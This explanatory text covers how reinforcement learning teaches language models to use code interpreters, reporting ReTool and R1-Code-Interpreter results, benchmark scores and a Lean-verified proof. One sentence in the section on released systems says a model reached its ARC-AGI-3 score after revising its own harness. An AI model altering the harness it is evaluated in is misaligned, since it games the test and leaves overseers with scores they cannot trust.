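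Training can also teach a model when to use a tool. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, started with written solutions to mathematics problems and replaced calculations in the text with Python code and its output. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the versions that still reached the right answer, then used reinforcement learning:

1. The model reasons in text and may write a block of code.
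2. At the end of the block, a control program pauses the model, runs the code and inserts the output or the error message.
3. The model continues from there and may write more code.
4. A right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Running code earns nothing in itself, so the model has to learn when it helps.

The table shows accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts at each.

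| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the interpreter | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the interpreter | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The interpreter version needed 400 training steps, while the text version took more than 1,000. Reinforcement learning also made the interpreter version's answers about 40% shorter, probably because short programs replaced long calculations. By the end of training, nearly 98% of these answers contained code.

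AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap between the text-trained model and the ReTool model amounts to about eight problems in 2024 and four in 2025. The models also differ in both their training and the tools available during the test, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Feng and colleagues did not report how the text-trained model does with an interpreter or how the ReTool model does without one. Later work such as *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) still follows their training framework.

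Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, separated access from training. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 107 kinds of reasoning and planning problems and tested them on 37 others. For the model with 14 billion parameters, the average scores were:

| Version | Score on the 37 test tasks |
|---|---|
| Untrained, text only | 44.1% |
| Untrained, with an interpreter | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuned on 6,500 successful solutions by GPT-4o | 60.1% |
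| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning with ordered problems, instead | 72.4% |

Tool access alone left average performance almost unchanged, because a gain on one group of tasks cancelled a loss on another. More than half of the total improvement came from imitating GPT-4o's use of text and code. In a separate test with a smaller model, fine-tuning on the same number of text-only solutions helped less.

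Ordinary reinforcement learning added little because it compares several attempts at the same problem and provides no training signal when all of them succeed or all fail. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the size of the signal depends on *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore ordered the problems by 4*p*(1 − *p*) and began with those the model solved about half the time.

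### Scores of released systems

Current systems score near the maximum on some of the hardest benchmarks with exact answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 4.8 reached 77.5% after revising its own harness. These results make it hard to claim that language models generally can't solve exact problems.

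However, a single score doesn't show whether a better result came from a larger model, more training, longer reasoning, more attempts or code that the system ran. Output length doesn't identify the cause either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which could mean that the models reasoned more efficiently or, as in ReTool, moved calculations from text into code.

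Testing the same model on the same problems with and without tools gives a better estimate of how much tools help. In tests by Chen, Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 58.6% in text and 70.9% with OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Its score rose by about 21 points on symbolic puzzles from SymBench and 14 on Reasoning Gym, but fell by 1.4 on the language-heavy tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. For the much newer GPT-5.4, results from Tong and colleagues imply a gain of about seven points from running the model's programs, if missing answers count as wrong.

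Even a matched comparison of a model with and without a tool measures only the overall effect of access. A model with an interpreter can calculate, search or check a guess, and it often gets extra turns and a different prompt. To find out which of these matters, researchers would have to introduce them one at a time. A model trained with an interpreter may also do unusually badly without it, which would exaggerate the tool's value.

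### A proof and its check

Written reasoning and outside checking serve separate purposes in mathematical proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves focus and had been open since 1991. A version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, followed the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

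Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The verdict doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds, who wrote it, or how many earlier attempts failed. Lean is therefore a sound verifier for the theorem as stated in its language, but people still have to confirm that this statement means the same as the original conjecture.

The check doesn't supply the ideas, which must come from whoever writes the proof. It establishes that the result is true, which matters most to mathematicians, but it doesn't show how much of the search took place in text, what code or human guidance contributed, or how often the same models fail on problems of similar difficulty. One accepted proof also doesn't show whether the models could have found a mistake in a faulty draft on their own.
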